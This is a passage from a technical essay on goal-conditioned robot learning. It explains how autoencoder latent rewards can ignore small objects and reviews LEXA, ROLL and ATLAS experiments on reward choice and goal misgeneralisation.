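For example, a robot arm might have to put a small screw in a tray. The camera image has 10,000 pixels, of which the dark arm covers 1,500 and the dark screw covers 9. If the autoencoder's error is the number of pixels it gets wrong, leaving the screw out of a reconstruction adds 9 to the error. Drawing the arm in a completely wrong place adds 3,000, because the pixels are wrong both where the arm was drawn and where it should be. With only two latent dimensions, training will favour an encoder that records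 the arm's position and omits the screw.

The practice goals are now arm positions. Suppose the user supplies an image with the arm at (3, 2) and the screw in the tray, while the real arm is at (3, 2) and the screw is still on the table. Both images have the latent (3, 2), so the reward is

−√((3 − 3)² + (2 − 2)²) = 0

The robot receives the highest possible reward for a task it has not started. More practice goals would cover the arm's positions more thoroughly without involving the screw. Favouring rare latents would not help either, because a screw in an unusual place does not make the latent unusual. A success rate based on latent distance would even be 100%.

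Ferraro, Mazzaglia and colleagues (2024) observed this kind of loss in *Representing Positional Information in Generative World Models for Object Manipulation*. They trained a Dreamer agent to move the tip of a simulated arm to a coloured target and varied the target's size in the image. When the target was less than 5 pixels across, the world model represented its position poorly and the policy had trouble reaching it. Giving the target much more weight in the model's training restored performance, but the right weight may differ between environments.

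In that experiment, the reward depended on the actual distance to the target, so the agent's value estimates fell along with its performance. An agent that computes its own reward from the faulty encoding would not have that warning sign.

The choice of reward can greatly affect LEXA's success rate, which in the simulated kitchen was 6.0% with cosine similarity and 37.5% with temporal distance. Mendonca and colleagues found a smaller gap in the scene with two blocks. They attribute the larger gap in the kitchen to its having many more objects, which are also harder to see.

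The kitchen results are good evidence that a reward can give too little weight to objects even when the practice goals include them. They are weaker evidence for the complete loss of information in the screw example. Temporal distance also uses features from the learned world model, so those features must have kept some information about the objects, and cosine similarity gave it too little weight. If two scenes had exactly the same features, temporal distance could not tell them apart either. The kitchen experiment also does not test the other half of the problem, which is generating goal images, because LEXA does not generate them.

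One remedy is to encode objects separately. *ROLL* (2020) uses one autoencoder to encode the whole scene for the policy, and trains a second on images from which a segmentation step has removed everything except the object. Practice goals and rewards come from the second autoencoder, which does not have to encode a large arm alongside a small object. The goals and rewards still share an encoder, though, so an object that the segmentation step misses would disappear from both. A check that does not use the encoder, such as a sensor in the tray, would at least reveal the failure.

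### Varying goals and environments together

One reply to the cheese example is that training could vary both the maze and the goals, which would break many accidental correlations. If the same room appears with the instruction to find a ball in one episode and a key in the next, a policy that always goes to the same place will fail in one of them.

Random combinations of tasks and levels are often impossible, such as an instruction to open a red door in a room without doors. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with ATLAS, a method that chooses tasks and levels as pairs. The levels are grid worlds with up to six rooms, and the tasks are sequences of up to five steps, such as going to a ball and then to a red square. ATLAS estimates the agent's regret on each pair and trains on the pairs where regret is high. This excludes both impossible pairs and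 those the agent has mastered.

ATLAS can also edit both halves of a pair. If the agent completes the first part of a task and then fails, one edit turns that part into a complete task, and another starts a new episode from where the agent stopped. Even when the initial pairs had only one room, one object and a one-step task, repeated edits produced problems complex enough to train a strong agent.

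Furelos-Blanco and colleagues sampled tasks and levels independently, so most initial pairs were impossible. Averaged over five seeds, agents trained on random pairs solved almost none of the problems in a large random sample, while both regret-based versions of ATLAS did far better. They also did better on 150 hand-designed problems. This is strong evidence that choosing pairs carefully makes it workable to vary tasks and levels together when few pairs are possible.

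The evidence that joint variation prevents goal misgeneralisation is less direct. The ATLAS experiments measured how many problems the agents solved, but included no tests designed to distinguish pursuit of each goal from pursuit of a likely proxy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues ran such tests, but with one fixed goal per environment. Their results give reason to expect that regret-based selection would also find informative pairs of goals and environments, if the generator can produce them and the regret estimates are reliable.

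Both sets of experiments also took place in simulators that could build a new level on demand. A world model trained on the robot's own recordings is a poor substitute, because those recordings never show an open drawer beside an unlit lamp, and the model will probably keep predicting a lit lamp whenever the drawer is open. Someone would have to disconnect the lamp during part of the training to break that correlation on a real robot.
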